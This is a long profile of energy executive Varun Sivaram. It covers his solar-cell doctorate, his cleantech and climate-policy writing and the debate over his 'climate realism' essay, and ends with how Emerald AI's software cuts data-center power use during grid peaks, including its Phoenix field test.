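# Varun Sivaram: career and public views, from solar physics to Emerald AI

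## Solar research and energy policy, to 2018

Varun Sivaram is an American physicist, author and energy executive. He founded and runs Emerald AI, a company whose software lets AI data centers use less electricity when the grid is short of it. He is also senior fellow for energy and climate at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank in New York. According to CFR's profile *Varun Sivaram*, he has been a senior US diplomat and an executive at two listed companies.

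Three terms from the electricity business come up at every stage of Sivaram's career. Peak demand is the most power a grid must supply at any one time. It lasts only a few hours of the year, often on very hot or very cold days, but utilities have to size their plants and lines for it, so some of that equipment stands idle the rest of the time. A grid connection, or interconnection, is the utility's permission for a site to draw a set amount of power, together with the equipment to deliver it. If a new customer would push the peak above what the existing lines can carry, the utility may have to build more before approving the connection. In *Turning AI Data Centers Into Grid Allies with Emerald AI*, MCJ describes long waits for connections as one of the main obstacles to new data centers, though MCJ is an investor and has a stake in that claim. Demand response means that customers reduce or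 shift their electricity use when the grid operator asks. For example, a factory might pause a furnace for two hours on a hot afternoon. This lowers the peak, so the same lines can serve more customers.

### The Oxford research

Sivaram earned two degrees at Stanford, in engineering physics and international relations, then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and completed a doctorate under the physicist Henry Snaith. The thesis, *Simulation, Synthesis, Sunlight*, was about dye-sensitized solar cells, a possible low-cost alternative to silicon. Sivaram dated it December 2013, but Oxford's record lists it under 2014.

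In a silicon panel, the same material absorbs sunlight and carries the resulting charge to the metal contacts. Making silicon that does both well requires high-temperature and vacuum processing. The dye-sensitized cell, which Brian O'Regan and Michael Grätzel invented in 1991, uses separate materials for the two jobs. A dye coats a porous layer of titanium dioxide, made by baking together particles about 20 nanometers across. When a dye molecule absorbs light, it passes an electron to the titanium dioxide, and the electron diffuses through the layer to an electrode on one side. A second material fills the pores. It replaces the dye's lost electron and in effect carries the leftover positive charge, called a hole, to the opposite electrode. The first cells used a liquid for this and had persistent problems with leaks and corrosion. Sivaram worked on the solid-state version, which uses an organic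 solid instead.

The cell's weak point is how electrons move through the titanium dioxide. The particles are full of defects that repeatedly trap and release electrons. Holes lie just across the pore wall, and an electron that recombines with one produces no current. A thicker film would hold more dye and absorb more light, but electrons would have to travel farther. The standard films in the thesis were only about two micrometers thick.

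The thesis gives simple formulas for this trade-off. Suppose an electron takes a time τ_trans to cross the film and survives on average for a time τ_n before it recombines. The share of electrons that the cell collects is then

η = τ_n / (τ_n + τ_trans).

Electrons diffuse at random, so the crossing time grows with the square of the thickness L: τ_trans = L² / 2.47D, where D measures how fast they spread. The distance an electron typically covers before recombining, the diffusion length, is √(Dτ_n). If the film is half as thick as the diffusion length, the formulas give a collection of about 91 percent. Double the thickness and it drops to 71 percent; triple it and the cell loses nearly half its electrons. Speeding the electrons up, which means raising D, would therefore allow thicker films that absorb more light. (Real cells are messier, as Sivaram warned, because D itself changes with the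 amount of charge in the film.)

One chapter examined the usual way of measuring η, in which researchers flash a light at a working cell and time how quickly the extra current and voltage die away. In simulations, the method was accurate only when the true η was above 90 percent. Sivaram did not find a general correction, and advised researchers to use steady-state measurements for poorer cells. Another chapter describes films made from tiny tin oxide wires instead of particles, with each wire apparently a single crystal. Electrons crossed these films three to five times faster than they crossed particle films, but the wires had much less surface for the dye to coat.

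The best-known result from this period was a porous form of titanium dioxide designed to combine fast electron transport with a large surface area. It appeared in *Nature* in 2013, with Edward Crossland as first author and Sivaram third of six. Fitzgerald (2013) described the method in *Mesoporous crystals*, a news item for *Physics Today*. The team packed silica beads 20 to 250 nanometers wide into a template and bathed it in titanium tetrachloride, which left seeds for crystal growth. Titanium dioxide then grew through the gaps between the beads, and the team etched the silica away. This left a porous single crystal that an electron could travel through without crossing the boundaries between thousands of separate particles. A prototype cell converted 7.3 percent of the incoming light into electricity, which Fitzgerald called a record for dye-filled cells made below 150 °C. Conventional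 titanium dioxide films need baking at about 500 °C, which rules out most plastics as a base.

In the thesis, Sivaram credited Crossland with supplying the crystals and described his own part as building devices and measuring how they conducted. In one experiment, a single crystal lay across a 500-nanometer gap between two gold electrodes. A crystal preheated to 850 °C had more than twice the conductivity of one preheated to 500 °C (1.20 × 10⁻³ versus 4.92 × 10⁻⁴ siemens per centimeter). In films, electrons in the hotter-treated crystals were about ten times as mobile when little charge was present, but the difference shrank as the charge increased. Sivaram proposed that heat drives oxygen out of the crystal and that each vacancy leaves behind spare electrons, which fill some of the traps that would otherwise slow later electrons. A test in vacuum supported this. Undyed films of the 850 °C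 crystals conducted about three times as well as the 500 °C ones in air, and nearly ten times as well in vacuum, where no oxygen could settle on the vacancies and capture the electrons.

However, better conduction did not improve the solar cells. Cells made with crystals from the different heat treatments performed about the same in full sun. When Sivaram and colleagues mixed the new crystals with ordinary particles, the most efficient blend contained mostly ordinary particles. The crystals made rough films and probably took up too little dye.

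Sivaram's thesis includes only one side experiment on perovskites, although many profiles describe the doctorate as research on perovskite solar cells. Perovskites are a family of crystals, in this case compounds of lead, a halogen such as iodine and an organic molecule, that absorb light very strongly. Researchers first used them in place of the dye in dye-sensitized cells, on the same titanium dioxide sponge. *Organic/Inorganic Metal Halide Perovskite Optoelectronic Devices beyond Solar Cells* reports that their efficiency rose from 6.54 percent in 2011 to 10.9 percent in 2012, in work by Michael Lee, Snaith and others, and to as much as 15 percent soon afterwards. Snaith's laboratory was therefore turning to perovskites while Sivaram was finishing there. In the thesis experiment, which used the tin oxide wires, the perovskite tripled the current that a dye gave, and the cell reached an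 efficiency of 0.97 percent. Sivaram's better-known work on perovskites was a later piece of journalism, the 2015 *Scientific American* article "Outshining Silicon".

### City hall, consulting and the Council on Foreign Relations

Sivaram began working on policy before finishing his doctorate. Antonio Villaraigosa, then mayor of Los Angeles, asked him for advice on the city's renewable energy plans, and Sivaram thanked the mayor in his thesis for trusting "an untested doctoral student". In 2013, Sivaram, Villaraigosa and Ron Nichols published "Powering Los Angeles with Renewable Energy" in *Nature Climate Change*. Porchlight Books' author biography, *Varun Sivaram*, also lists a post as senior energy adviser to the New York governor's office and work at the consultancy McKinsey & Company.

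By 2016 Sivaram was a fellow at CFR. He later directed its program on energy security and climate change while teaching a course on clean energy innovation at Georgetown University. Nearly everything he wrote at CFR was about innovation. A 2016 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argued for a larger American effort in energy research. *Digital Decarbonization*, which he edited in 2018, collected proposals for using digital technology in energy systems, along with warnings about privacy and cyberattacks.

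### Why clean-energy start-ups lost money

Sivaram's most empirical work from the CFR years was *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016), which examined why venture capital funds lost more than half of the $25 billion they put into clean energy technology, or cleantech, between 2006 and 2011. These funds buy stakes in young companies, typically ten to twenty, and expect most to fail. One or two have to pay back ten to a hundred times the investment, and fairly soon, because a fund usually lasts only ten years.

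They used public data to follow every cleantech, software and medical technology company that raised its first large round of venture money, the "A round", in those six years. For each sector they worked out how many companies failed to pay back their A-round investors and what annual return those investors earned. More than 90 percent of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 did not return even the original money. Within cleantech the results differed enormously:

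| Type of cleantech company | Returned per dollar of A-round money |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Finance for building projects with proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other, such as efficiency consultants | 20 cents |

These figures rest on quite a few guesses, which the authors disclose. The data did not include investors' stakes, so the authors assumed 12 percent, with a range of 8 to 16. Where a buyer had not disclosed a price, they assumed that investors broke even. They generally counted a company as a total loss if it had gone three years without new funding or a sale. Different assumptions could not plausibly turn 5 cents into a profit.

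Software did better than the rest, but how much better depends heavily on Nest, the thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. Cleantech companies funded in 2010 earned their investors 45 percent a year with Nest in the sample and lost 23 percent a year without it. At the assumed 12 percent stake, the sale would have paid Nest's A-round investors about $384 million, a large sum compared with the roughly $600 million that A-round investors lost on all the materials companies together.

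The financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a glut of Chinese solar panels all contributed to the losses, but Gaddy and colleagues did not think bad luck was the main cause. A company with a new solar material had to spend years on the science, pay for a factory, and then compete with cheap silicon in a commodity market. Solyndra, which made cylindrical solar tubes, went bankrupt in this way despite $500 million in federal loan guarantees. Drug and biotechnology start-ups also need time and money, but large drug companies buy them. In *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*, a summary for CFR dated July 26, 2016, Sivaram wrote that cleantech lacked such buyers. Biomedical start-ups were twice as likely as cleantech ones to find a buyer, since utilities and oil companies rarely invested in new firms or in their own research.

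Sivaram and his co-authors argued that it would be wrong, and potentially disastrous, to conclude from the table that cleantech should stick to software. The world's energy system, they wrote, needs "a transformation that software alone cannot accomplish", a phrase the Council on Foreign Relations post repeats from the paper. They wanted other funding for hardware, from wealthy investors prepared to wait, corporations, and governments that would pay for more research and share the cost of first full-scale plants. Sivaram later founded a software company, which is consistent with the paper because it objected only to expecting energy software to do everything.

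A reply on Unreasonable Group's website to Gaddy and Sivaram's *Financial Times* article complained that they had skewed the data and conclusions on breakthrough climate technology, and argued that private money should go into building clean-energy infrastructure. The table's figure for companies that raised finance for projects, which returned a quarter of their A-round money, does not refute this argument because it measures the return on shares in start-ups. A solar farm can pay its owners steadily even if the young firm that arranged the deal fails.

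Estimates of the collapse in cleantech funding also differ. Gaddy and colleagues reported that funding fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013 and stayed there. Brookings, which used a broader definition that included nuclear power, transportation, water and later funding rounds, found that U.S. funding fell nearly 30 percent, from $7.5 billion in 2011 to $5.24 billion in 2016. A journal version of Gaddy's study, by Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017), kept the main finding that investors got back less than half their money.

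### *Taming the Sun*

In *Taming the Sun* (MIT Press, 2018), Sivaram argued that the growth of solar power might stall, although panels had become cheap and were selling fast, and many people assumed solar would take over the grid. His reason was value deflation. All the panels in a region produce power at the same hours, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty and is worth less than the one before.

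For example, a hypothetical town might need 100 megawatts at noon. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants supply the first 40 at $20 per megawatt-hour, efficient gas plants the next 30 at $40, and old gas plants the last 30 at $80. As in most electricity markets, every plant receives the price charged by the most expensive one running, so power at noon sells for $80.

Now someone builds 20 megawatts of solar. The other plants still have to supply 80, so the old gas plants still run and the panels earn $80 per megawatt-hour, or $1,600 an hour. At 50 megawatts of solar, the old gas plants can shut down at noon, the price falls to $40, and the panels earn $2,000 an hour. At 80 megawatts, only nuclear and hydro are left, the price is $20, and the panels earn $1,600 an hour, the same as when there were a quarter as many. Beyond 100 megawatts, another panel is worth nothing at noon. After sunset, the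 town still needs its old gas plants and still pays $80 per megawatt-hour.

Cheaper panels may therefore not be enough. If solar power costs $50 per megawatt-hour to produce, the first 20 megawatts make a good profit, but the next 30 eliminate that profit for early and late investors alike. The cost has to fall faster than the value. Sivaram and the analyst Shayle Kann had made a related case in a 2016 *Nature Energy* paper, "Solar Power Needs a More Ambitious Cost Target".

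The book called for three kinds of innovation. Financial innovation would attract large investors, whose money is cheaper, and fund solar power in poor villages as well as desert solar farms. Technological innovation would replace today's panels with lightweight coatings that cost little more than paint, and would store solar energy as fuel. This part of the book reflects Sivaram's years in Snaith's laboratory. Systemic innovation would make grids, and the energy systems around them, flexible enough to handle intermittent solar power.

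The *Financial Times* later named it one of the best books of the decade. The argument does have a weakness, because the town example changes only the amount of solar, and value deflation is less severe when the rest of the grid can adjust. A battery that charges at noon and sells after dark raises the noon price and lowers the evening price, as does a customer who moves power use from evening to noon. Suppose the town has 80 megawatts of solar, needs 100 megawatts in the evening as well, and persuades its factories to move 30 of those to noon. The noon price rises from $20 to $40, which helps the owners of the panels, and the evening price falls from $80 to $40 because the old gas plants no longer have to run.

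## Industry, the State Department and climate realism, 2018 to 2025

### ReNew Power

In 2018 Sivaram left CFR to become chief technology officer of ReNew Power, India's largest renewable power producer. ReNew Power (2018) announced the appointment on October 11 and said his office would be in Gurugram, near Delhi. In May 2018 the company had 3.92 gigawatts of wind and solar plants running and nearly 2 more gigawatts on the way. Sivaram's job was to bring new technology into the existing business, find new lines of business that technology made possible, and encourage innovation across the company.

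In Renewable Watch's *Interview with Dr Varun Sivaram* (2019), Sivaram said the chairman, Sumant Sinha, was the main reason for his move. He also described a problem close to value deflation. If India reached its target of 175 gigawatts of renewable power, he said, output in a southern state such as Andhra Pradesh could far exceed the state's entire demand on a hot July day. He listed the usual remedies, such as more transmission lines, storage, and coal and gas plants that can run flexibly. He also called flexible demand "crucial", and suggested demand response from factories and higher prices for charging electric cars at busy hours. Emerald AI, which he later founded, applies the idea of flexible demand to data centers.

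Sivaram led research and development at ReNew and concentrated on using AI to improve the performance of its wind and solar plants, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, the Columbia University institute he joined next. During those years the *Economic Times* listed ReNew among India's most innovative companies, the only energy firm it chose. It is hard to say what ReNew gained from Sivaram's work, because the award went to the company and the Center gave no figure for extra electricity or money saved. He had left by April 29, 2020, when an event notice from the Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) listed ReNew as his most recent post.

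### *Energizing America* and the money that followed

The 2016 study of venture capital had recommended that governments, among others, help pay for energy hardware. *Energizing America* (2020), by Sivaram, Colin Cunliff, David Hart and two co-authors, proposed tripling federal funding for clean energy innovation to $25 billion by 2025 and included a detailed budget. The money would go to research, development and demonstration (building the first full-scale plants). The book was a joint project of the Columbia center and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

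Much more money did follow. The infrastructure law of 2021 gave the Energy Department $62 billion over five years. Chong and Hart (2022), in *Further Energizing Innovation in Fiscal Year 2023*, calculated that $41.7 billion of this could go to research, development and demonstration, or about $8 billion a year on top of the regular budget. If Congress also granted the administration's request for 2023, the total would pass $19 billion, and they considered that on track for $25 billion by 2025. (Hart, as a co-author of the book, was assessing his own plan.)

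Funding fell well short of the target. In November 2025, Hart, Cody and colleagues (2025) set the same $25 billion goal, now for 2030, in *Reclaiming American Leadership in Energy Innovation*, a new roadmap for the policy group Clean Tomorrow. According to SolarQuarter's *Clean Tomorrow Report Calls for $25 Billion DOE Investment* (2025), this would be 80 percent more than in 2025, so 2025 funding was about $14 billion, a little over half of what Sivaram and his co-authors had wanted.

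Other counts are lower still, because they include different programs. *DOE Budget Authority for Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration Database* (Gallagher and Anadon, 2025) puts the 2025 budget at $5.8 billion in 2020 dollars, or $7.8 billion with basic energy science. The Department of Energy also does not necessarily spend what Congress provides. EFI Foundation's *DOE's 2025 in Review* reports that in 2025 the department committed only 2 percent of an available $80 billion to science and energy innovation.

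President Trump proposed cutting funding for energy research and development by 32.5 percent for 2026. Congress cut it by 2.6 percent, according to Hart and Claire Cody in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Federal Energy Innovation Investment*. Funding for nuclear research rose 23.5 percent, while funding for efficiency and renewable energy fell 11.3 percent.

It is hard to credit the book with the 2021 increase. Chong and Hart noted that many expert studies had called for more funding, and the infrastructure law had support from both parties. John Kerry, the former secretary of state, endorsed the book and soon afterwards became Sivaram's boss.

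### The First Movers Coalition

From 2021 to 2023, Sivaram worked on the staff of Kerry, President Biden's Special Presidential Envoy for Climate, a new post with a seat on the National Security Council. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Dr. Varun Sivaram Joins Biden-Harris Administration as Senior Adviser* announced his appointment, and he later became managing director for clean energy. In a 2025 interview on Resources Radio, the podcast of the research institute Resources for the Future, he said he had created a dialogue with India on climate finance, a climate and energy partnership with Germany, and the First Movers Coalition.

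The coalition is a group of companies that promise to buy low-carbon steel, fuel and similar goods before these can compete on price. Suppose ordinary steel costs $700 a ton and a new plant could make nearly carbon-free steel for $900. Few banks would finance the plant, because no customer has to pay the extra $200. But the cost is unlikely to fall until somebody has built a few plants and learned from them. If a carmaker promises to buy 100,000 tons a year at $900, the plant's owners can show the bank $90 million in expected annual sales. The carmaker pays an extra $20 million a year, but if each car contains about a ton of steel, that adds only about $200 per car. The promise protects an early plant from the kind of price competition that ruined Solyndra.

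The coalition launched at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. Sivaram said on Resources Radio that it had brought together more than 100 large companies, with pledges worth billions of dollars. He described himself as its creator, but according to the biography published with the World Economic Forum's *Is AI the energy technology the world has been waiting for?*, he created it "along with the World Economic Forum". The pledges are promises rather than completed purchases of steel or fuel. A bank will want a contract with a price, a quantity and a delivery date, so a general pledge helps finance a plant only once the company turns it into such a contract.

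### Ørsted

Ørsted, a Danish company and the world's largest producer of offshore wind power, announced Sivaram's appointment in February 2023. He joined the group executive team and, according to a World Economic Forum profile, was responsible for strategy, innovation, capital allocation, partnerships, and mergers and acquisitions. He led a team of 200, according to a later Forum profile. Sivaram also sat on a nine-member investment committee that approved spending $10 billion on an offshore wind farm.

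In fall 2023, Ørsted abandoned Ocean Wind 1 and 2, two wind farms planned off New Jersey, and wrote down the value of its American projects by billions of dollars. Sivaram's place on the executive team does not establish how much he influenced these decisions or the $10 billion investment. He had left Ørsted by April 2025, when CFR described him as a former executive there.

### The climate realism essay

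On April 7, 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) launched the Climate Realism Initiative, with Sivaram as director. Axios called it a "seven-figure program" in *“Climate realism” stresses security, mitigation and resilience*. In *CFR Launches New Climate Realism Initiative*, the council set out three projects, on the risks of a warmer world, competition in clean technology, and ways to avert the worst warming. Sivaram told Axios that he was speaking for himself and that other scholars in the program would have different views. He had founded Emerald AI by then, although the short biography that CFR printed with his opening essay does not mention it.

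In that essay, *We Need a Fresh Approach to Climate Policy*, Sivaram proposed a doctrine for American policy that he hoped could survive a change of party in the White House. It was "realistic" in that he expected the world to miss its climate targets, and "realist" in the foreign policy sense, in that he assumed every country would pursue its own interests and thought the United States should too. The essay opens with four common beliefs about climate policy that Sivaram considered fallacies.

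Sivaram did not think the world could still meet its climate targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2 °C, but he expected 3 °C or more by the end of the century. Overhauling the world's energy system would take roughly $10 trillion a year, which he thought voters and governments would not accept. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Climate Change Realism on Earth Day 2025, With Varun Sivaram* (2025), he put current investment at just over $2 trillion, much of it in technologies such as solar and wind that are already economical.

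Sivaram also disputed the idea that cutting emissions inside the United States makes a meaningful difference. He estimated that the country will produce around 5 percent of the world's emissions between 2025 and 2100 (5 to 7 percent, he said on Resources Radio), and that China and the emerging economies will produce more than 85 percent. He doubted that American cuts would inspire other countries. When Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy at a cost he put at $1.2 trillion, governments in Europe and Asia mostly complained about the effect on their trade.

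Sivaram conceded that hardly anyone else measures emissions this way. He chose future emissions because they are the only ones people can still change. That is a fair reason to leave out the past when asking what to do next, but a small share of future emissions does not show that American cuts are a poor investment. A ton of carbon dioxide from Ohio warms the planet as much as a ton from Indonesia, so whether to cut it depends on what the cut costs and how much damage it prevents. Each cut is worth more if climate change will be severe, and Sivaram thinks it could be very bad. His case is stronger as a claim about priorities, because a cheap new technology can spread to countries that emit far more, which a cut at home does not do by itself. Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary who gave the keynote at the launch, was among those who warned that it was dangerous to say American emissions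 don't matter. Sivaram replied that the claim might weaken political will but was not wrong.

Sivaram also rejected the idea that climate change is a manageable risk for the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's central estimate is that warming will leave the economy 6 percent smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be. He was more worried about "tail risks", unlikely but disastrous outcomes such as seven feet of sea-level rise or the destruction of whole cities. He put the chance of disaster in a world at least 3 °C warmer at more than 5 percent, and compared planning for it to buying life insurance.

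The last belief on his list is that a shift to clean energy is bound to be good for America. The United States is the world's largest producer of oil and gas, while China dominates solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. Sivaram feared that the shift would be fast enough for the United States to lose its advantage in oil and gas, but too slow to prevent catastrophic warming.

The policy recommendations have three "pillars". The first is preparation for at least 3 °C of warming. Sivaram wanted the government to spend more on disaster response and to stop shielding homeowners from insurance prices that would discourage building in dangerous places. He also wanted it to prepare for mass migration and for military competition in a melting Arctic, and to pay down the national debt so that it could afford to adapt later.

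The second pillar is to build clean technology industries that can compete internationally. Sivaram criticized the Biden administration, in which he had served, on this point. He wrote that more than 90 percent of its $30 billion in federal support for battery manufacturing went to lithium-ion batteries, a market China had already won. He would have put much more into solid-state batteries, advanced nuclear and new kinds of geothermal power. In the CFR interview he suggested dividing money about equally between building existing technology on a large scale and developing the next generation. He said the split under Biden had felt like 95 to 5. This was much the same priority as in *Energizing America*, though he now justified it more by competition with China.

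The third pillar, averting the most extreme warming, contains the most contentious proposals. Sivaram called geoengineering the most plausible route. The best-known version would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. He wanted the United States to urgently develop and test such methods for use in an emergency, though he acknowledged they are speculative. They also create moral hazard, since countries may stop cutting emissions if they think geoengineering can lower temperatures instead. On Resources Radio he went further and agreed with the scientist David Keith that geoengineering should be among the options from the start.

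Sivaram also wanted rich countries to make China and emerging economies cut their emissions, using tariffs and "climate clubs", groups of countries that penalize large and fast-growing emitters. He admitted this was unfair. But he argued that foreign emissions worsen the storms and fires that destroy American towns, and that the effects are like those of a missile attack. He therefore wanted every tool available, from "diplomatic and economic coercion to military might". He compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a terrible war helps keep the peace.

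### Critics and replies

Sivaram said on Resources Radio that almost everyone he spoke to agreed with about three-quarters of the essay, but each person rejected a different quarter. In their published criticism, ITIF and the Breakthrough Institute, which had ties to Sivaram, both accepted much of the essay but objected to the passage on coercion.

ITIF, where Sivaram had been a senior fellow, agreed in *CFR's "Climate Realism" Regrettably Strays Into Climate Imperialism* that net zero by 2050 is out of reach, that American cuts make little difference and that better technology should come first. But it called coercing poorer countries immoral, arguing that tariffs and forcing them to buy more expensive energy would slow their growth. It also thought the plan would fail, since no Western ally would support it and lower-income countries would adopt clean energy only when it roughly matched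 fossil fuels on price and performance.

This practical objection is difficult for Sivaram because his second pillar relies on the same logic. If American companies can make clean technology cheap enough, emerging economies will want to buy it without threats. Coercion matters mainly where the clean option still costs more, and there it would make poor countries poorer. On Resources Radio he put more weight on incentives. For example, the United States could buy zero-carbon steel from Mexico or India. This would extend the idea behind the First Movers Coalition to trade policy, though American steelmakers would object.

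Common Dreams, a progressive news site, attacked the essay for letting the United States escape responsibility. It pointed out that the United States and the European Union have produced more than half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions since the late 1800s, while 39 small island states have produced less than 1 percent and may lose much of their land to the sea. It argued that a country is hypocritical if it ignores its own emissions and then claims to lead the world on climate. It also complained that Sivaram did not describe a world 3 °C warmer. That complaint is only partly fair, because the essay mentions hundreds of millions of refugees and increasingly deadly disasters, though it focuses mostly on the consequences for Americans.

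When the Resources Radio host raised the moral case for historical responsibility, Sivaram said, "I'm not a priest. I do not offer absolution." He largely accepted the argument and said it resonated with him personally. But he thought it had little bearing on foreign policy, because officials have a duty to American voters, who will not send trillions of dollars abroad. He also denied giving up on cutting emissions. He wanted to cut them fastest where most future emissions will come from, and would support American cuts as part of a binding agreement with China. That answers the charge of indifference, but a critic who thinks rich countries have obligations to poorer ones will not accept that voters' reluctance removes them.

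The most personal criticism came from the Breakthrough Institute, a research center in Berkeley that favors technological solutions to environmental problems and had appointed Sivaram to its board in July 2023 (Breakthrough Institute 2023). In the institute's *The Worst Thing About the “Climate Crisis”*, a longtime colleague argued that the essay combined exaggerated alarm about the climate with nationalism. The colleague wrote that people who believe foreign power plants threaten their country's survival can justify closing borders, keeping poor countries poor and even bombing them, and noted that the average American causes seven times the emissions of the average Indian.

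In correspondence that the institute published, Sivaram said that military force would not be "a first resort" for reducing emerging economies' emissions in the near term, but he did not rule it out. He personally considered it immoral to push those countries to decarbonize faster than suits their development, but he repeated that American policymakers must pursue American interests. He also doubted that climate clubs, which the essay had recommended, would achieve much, because their rich members would account for so little of future emissions.

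Much of the dispute is about how dangerous climate change is. The Breakthrough Institute argued that 3 °C of warming this century would require the climate to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, emissions to keep growing strongly, or probably both, so planners should not treat it as their central scenario. It added that Sivaram did not regard such scenarios as the central estimate either. This conflates two of his claims. He does treat 3 °C as the most realistic expectation, but he calls catastrophic damage at that temperature a tail risk. One could therefore accept his temperature forecast and still think that a rich country would cope. Sivaram said that "the rest of my argument falls apart" if climate change turns out to be manageable, and he called his claim about catastrophic risk possibly the weakest part of the essay.

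## Emerald AI: founding, software and field tests, 2024 to 2026

Sivaram had been running Emerald AI for several months when CFR published the climate realism essay. Accounts of the founding date differ slightly. Blum (2026), in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*, counted 16 months from the founding to the end of March 2026, which implies November 2024. In February 2026 Sivaram told MCJ that he had founded the company "about a year and a month ago", or around January 2025. The dates may refer to different steps. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures says in *Emerald AI* that it invested in 2024, while Janney (2026), in *Emerald AI raises $22.7M, new SEC filing reports*, gives 2025 as the year of incorporation. Sivaram is the only founder, but he told MCJ that he considers Radical Ventures a co-founder because it provided the first money.

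Sivaram traces the company to his time at a large renewable energy developer. He told Blum he noticed that demand from AI was growing faster than anyone could build power plants, while the wait for a grid connection was getting longer. "I realized we couldn't build our way out of this," he said. Part of the idea had appeared earlier in *Taming the Sun*, which described Microsoft's work on moving computing between sites to follow clean energy. Sivaram also cited a climate motive on the energy podcast Volts, saying he believes flexible data centers will make it easier to add wind and solar power to the grid.

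Emerald mainly offers data centers a larger or earlier grid connection. In Sivaram's example, a site that draws 50 megawatts might get another 25 immediately instead of waiting ten years, provided it cuts back when the grid is short of power. Utilities also pay for demand response, but he conceded on Volts that these payments are worth far less than the connection. He told MCJ that leaving an AI chip idle for an hour costs about a hundred times as much as the electricity it saves. A data center will therefore agree to cut back only if it rarely has to and doing so does little harm to its computing.

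### Investors

In the 2016 venture capital study, energy software companies were the only cleantech companies that had made money for early investors. Emerald, an energy software company, raised money quickly. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $24.5 million. Its backers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), included the chipmaker NVIDIA, John Kerry, the venture capitalist John Doerr, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Radical Ventures and Lowercarbon Capital led another $18 million investment in October.

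In March 2026 the company completed a $25 million round led by Energy Impact Partners. NVIDIA invested again, as did the equipment makers Siemens, Eaton and GE Vernova, and IQT, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Axios had put the company's valuation in that round at roughly $250 million. By August the valuation was $1.05 billion. In *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, Dina (2026) reported that Energize Capital and DCVC led a $150 million round at that valuation, with money from NVIDIA, the German utility RWE, Aramco Ventures and others. The four rounds add up to $217.5 million, slightly less than Dina's total of more than $220 million.

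Some of these investors also help to test the product. NVIDIA makes the chips that Emerald controls, and its employees co-wrote the test papers. On the podcast Cleaning Up (2026), Sivaram called Emerald "a startup supported by National Grid", the British network company that helped run its London test. These partners know grids and chips well, but they also have a stake in the results.

### How Emerald Conductor answers a request

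A utility that expects a very hot afternoon may want a data center to use 25 percent less power for three hours. The data center may know this some days ahead, because Emerald can pass on demand forecasts. The utility then sends a signal specifying the cut's size, start time and length, and how fast power use should fall and recover. Emerald Conductor, the company's software, receives the signal and has to reduce the power used by the jobs that are running.

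Each job has a flexibility tier, which indicates how much slowdown its user will accept. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) defines four tiers. Flex 0 jobs must not slow down at all, while Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs can slow down by up to 10, 25 and 50 percent respectively, averaged over three to six hours. A Flex 3 job could therefore stop completely for three hours if it ran at full speed for another three.

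Sivaram told Volts that in commercial use, customers label their own jobs and specify which kinds of interference each job can tolerate. For example, a company fine-tuning a model (adapting a finished model to a particular task) can often wait an hour. A benchmarking run cannot use slower chips, because the result would be wrong.

A second program, the Emerald Simulator, predicts how each possible action would change a job's speed and power use. It then recommends a plan that reaches the utility's target without breaking the limits on any job. Conductor can carry out the plan in three ways:

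- It can cap the power of the chips, which then run at a lower clock speed. This takes effect almost at once, and a mild cap costs many jobs little speed.
- It can pause a job. This saves a lot of power, but a training job first has to store its progress so that it can resume later.
- It can give a job fewer chips, so that the job continues more slowly.

A "greedy" plan starts with the most flexible jobs and disturbs as few users as possible, while a "fair" plan spreads the slowdown over all the jobs according to their tiers. In the Phoenix test, a fair plan that combined power caps with pauses gave the best compromise between total speed and the number of jobs affected. After the event, Conductor raises the power gradually, since restarting everything at once could create a new peak. It also sends the utility a log of the power readings as proof. Customers who do not want outside software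 controlling their chips can receive only the recommendations and make the changes themselves.

Conductor can also move work to another site. This works well for chatbots. Their users expect an immediate answer, but a question contains very little data and can travel from Virginia to Chicago in milliseconds. Training is harder to move because it involves so much data. Sivaram told MCJ that operators would probably not want to pause or move the largest training runs, since these depend on huge numbers of chips working in step.

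On-site batteries and generators can make up the rest of a cut. If a data center has to reduce its draw by 10 megawatts for eight hours, a battery alone would need to hold 80 megawatt-hours. If slower computing saves 6 megawatts, the battery has to cover only 4, which takes 32 megawatt-hours. Diesel generators are of limited use because running them regularly often violates their air permits, as Sivaram told Latitude Media.

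### Phoenix, May 2025

Emerald's first field test used 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The test was part of DCFlex, a program of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. Earlier studies of demand response in data centers, some of them by Emerald's chief scientist, Ayse Coskun, had mostly used simulations or ordinary processors.

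Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and the Salt River Project, required the cluster to use 25 percent less than its average power for three hours, take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, and stay below its earlier level afterwards. It did so on May 1 and May 3, during each utility's peak demand. In a third test, a re-enactment of a California power emergency in August 2020, it cut its power use by 15 percent and then by another 10 percent. Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total. They reported that the cluster met the power target every time and that no job slowed down more than its label allowed.

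The power savings were small in absolute terms. The 256 chips are rated at about 400 watts each, so together they draw at most about 102 kilowatts, and a 25 percent cut saves at most about 26 kilowatts. The site Emerald hopes to control in Manassas, Virginia, is more than 900 times as large as the test cluster.

Emerald had also studied each job in advance to learn how its speed changed with power. Even so, the simulator's predictions had a typical error of 4.52 percent of average power (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). At an average of 100 kilowatts, the error would be about 4.5 kilowatts, or 18 percent of a 25-kilowatt cut. To be sure of meeting a strict limit, the software would have to leave a margin or correct itself as it runs.

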